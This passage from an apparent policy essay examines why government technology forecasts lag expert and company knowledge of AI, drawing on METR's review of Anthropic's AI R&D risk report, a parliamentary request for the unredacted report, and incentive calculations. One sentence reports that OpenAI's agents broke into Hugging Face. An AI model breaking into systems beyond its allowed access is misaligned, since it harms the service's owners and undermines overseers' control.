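The shortfall is about one month with METR's lowest figure and 23 months with its highest. The official could have made this mistake even while reading every expert promptly, because many outside experts had made it too. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but the internal models made that argument untenable.

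Secrecy mainly causes expert error, because a company's secret data can't change the opinion of experts who have not seen it. A government that surveyed outside specialists every month would have had no lag behind expert opinion in the summer of 2026, but it might still have been most of a year behind what companies knew.

Secrecy explains only part of the surprise. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a new model, and one card gave about 1.7. An attentive official could have found those figures. METR added an outside judgement of whether to believe them, which matters because companies have sometimes misjudged their own position. In May, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI doing AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion,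 partly because it relied on a small staff survey (METR, 2026). After seeing the private version of the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR gave this judgement on 5 November, 16 weeks after mid-July.

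The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly six months' work for one person. Many governments could afford that, although people with METR's experience are scarce.

Companies can also limit what a government may read. In late November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business, innovation, science and trade committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She said that the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, that a reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from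 a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic's reason is serious, because if competitors learned from a report how to speed up, the danger it described would increase. Restricting the report to confidential readers, as is done with intelligence estimates, would avoid this, but the public would then have to trust those readers. A parliament would also need staff who could understand the data. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The board of the old Office of Technology Assessment would have had both the legal power to do so and its own analysts.

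Another Commons committee had asked ministers in September whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Both committees wanted evidence but could not count on getting it, so the obstacle in this case was not a lack of demand.

### The cost of being wrong

To illustrate the argument from incentives, suppose an official will suffer three times as much for a false alarm as for a missed warning. If p is the probability that the technology arrives in time, the expected penalty is 3 × (1 − p) for giving the warning and p for staying silent. The warning is the safer choice only when p is above 75 per cent. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

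Müller and Bostrom's survey put the chance of human-level machines at 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075, and a straight line between those points reaches 75 per cent in about 2062. An official penalised equally for a false alarm and a missed warning would write "probably by 2040", while a colleague who feared a false alarm more, and so required a 75 per cent chance, would write "probably by 2062". The 22-year gap comes from the officials' incentives, not from slow procedure or expert error. If the public would suffer nine times as much from a missed warning as from a false alarm, it would want to hear as soon as the chance reached 10 per cent, which in this survey was 2022.

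This shows that incentives could cause a large delay, but the three-to-one ratio is invented, because nobody seems to have measured the penalties that officials expect. The known cases suggest that officials get into trouble for contradicting powerful people, whether their forecasts are optimistic or pessimistic. The Office of Technology Assessment angered conservatives with a pessimistic forecast when it doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality control in 1984 but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the programme, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said in 2016 that the office had simply reported that the technology would not work as claimed.

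In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group. This US intelligence office wrote *Global Trends*, a look at the next two decades published every four years. Gabbard's office said that a draft of the next edition had broken professional standards and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. Whether or not those criticisms were fair, foresight staff elsewhere will have noticed that the office was closed after writing the draft.

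Stakeholders can also shape a forecast before anyone is punished. The US government and its departments publish lists of critical technologies, which guide research money and export controls. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, a one-year US pilot project, reviewed the history of these lists in *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment* and found that they had often been "little more than reflections of stakeholder interests". Committees usually write the lists by consensus, and members bring their agencies' missions with them. The United States still has no working definition of "critical", and three lists from 2022 and 2023 overlap substantially on 11 of their 18 categories.

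The critique concerns what gets onto a list, not how late the list is. It may even be a reason to expect less lag, because an agency that wants money for a technology has a strong reason to add it early, though it has less reason to remove an old priority.

NNCTA also noted that the results of a technology policy may take 10 to 30 years or more to appear, far longer than a political cycle. Few officials are still in post when anyone can check their forecasts, so they have less fear of error and no reward for accuracy. In the same chapter, John Alic, Tom Mitchell and Granger Morgan advise assessors to identify the likely direction of change rather than concentrate on exact dates. Their example is solar power, whose price in 2019 was already below what experts had expected for 2030. Direction is easier to get right, but a parliament deciding when to pay for retraining still needs some idea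 of the date.

### Which explanation fits best

Of the explanations for official lag, demand fits the record best, provided it comes with a deadline somebody cares about. The clearest evidence is GO-Science's first set of AI scenarios. Staff worked fast while the 2023 summit was weeks away, then left the finished text unpublished for more than a year. The office still had its expertise and evidence, but its audience needed the work less urgently. The four Australian academics who reported on generative AI within weeks were also responding to a minister, and they had far fewer staff than the Office of Technology Assessment.

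A request alone does not guarantee a fast assessment. The Academies' study of AI and work missed its legal deadline by nearly two years. Narrow questions may also help explain the fast cases. Ministers tend to ask narrow questions in a crisis, and a short answer to a narrow question is quicker to write, whoever asks.

Staffing explains which subjects an office covers, and GAO's growth since 2019 is decent evidence of this, but staffing only weakly explains how long each report takes.

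Lack of access explains little of the record before 2022, when surveys of researchers were available and the researchers' dates for general AI hardly moved. Since then, lack of access has become the most serious of the four problems, at least for AI, because it puts outside experts behind as well as officials, and faster procedures cannot fix that. The METR assessment is the best evidence, but it covers one company that volunteered. Companies less willing to be examined may have more to hide, or may have made less progress.

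Incentives probably affect wording more than timing. An official who fears blame can publish promptly and write "at least decades".

All of these judgements rest on case studies, most of them written because something had gone wrong. Offices that kept up with expert opinion would have left little trace in the literature. Governments could produce better evidence cheaply if each assessment recorded the dates of its request, evidence cutoff, completion and publication. With a few hundred such records, a researcher could see whether offices with more staff, firmer deadlines or better access take less time.
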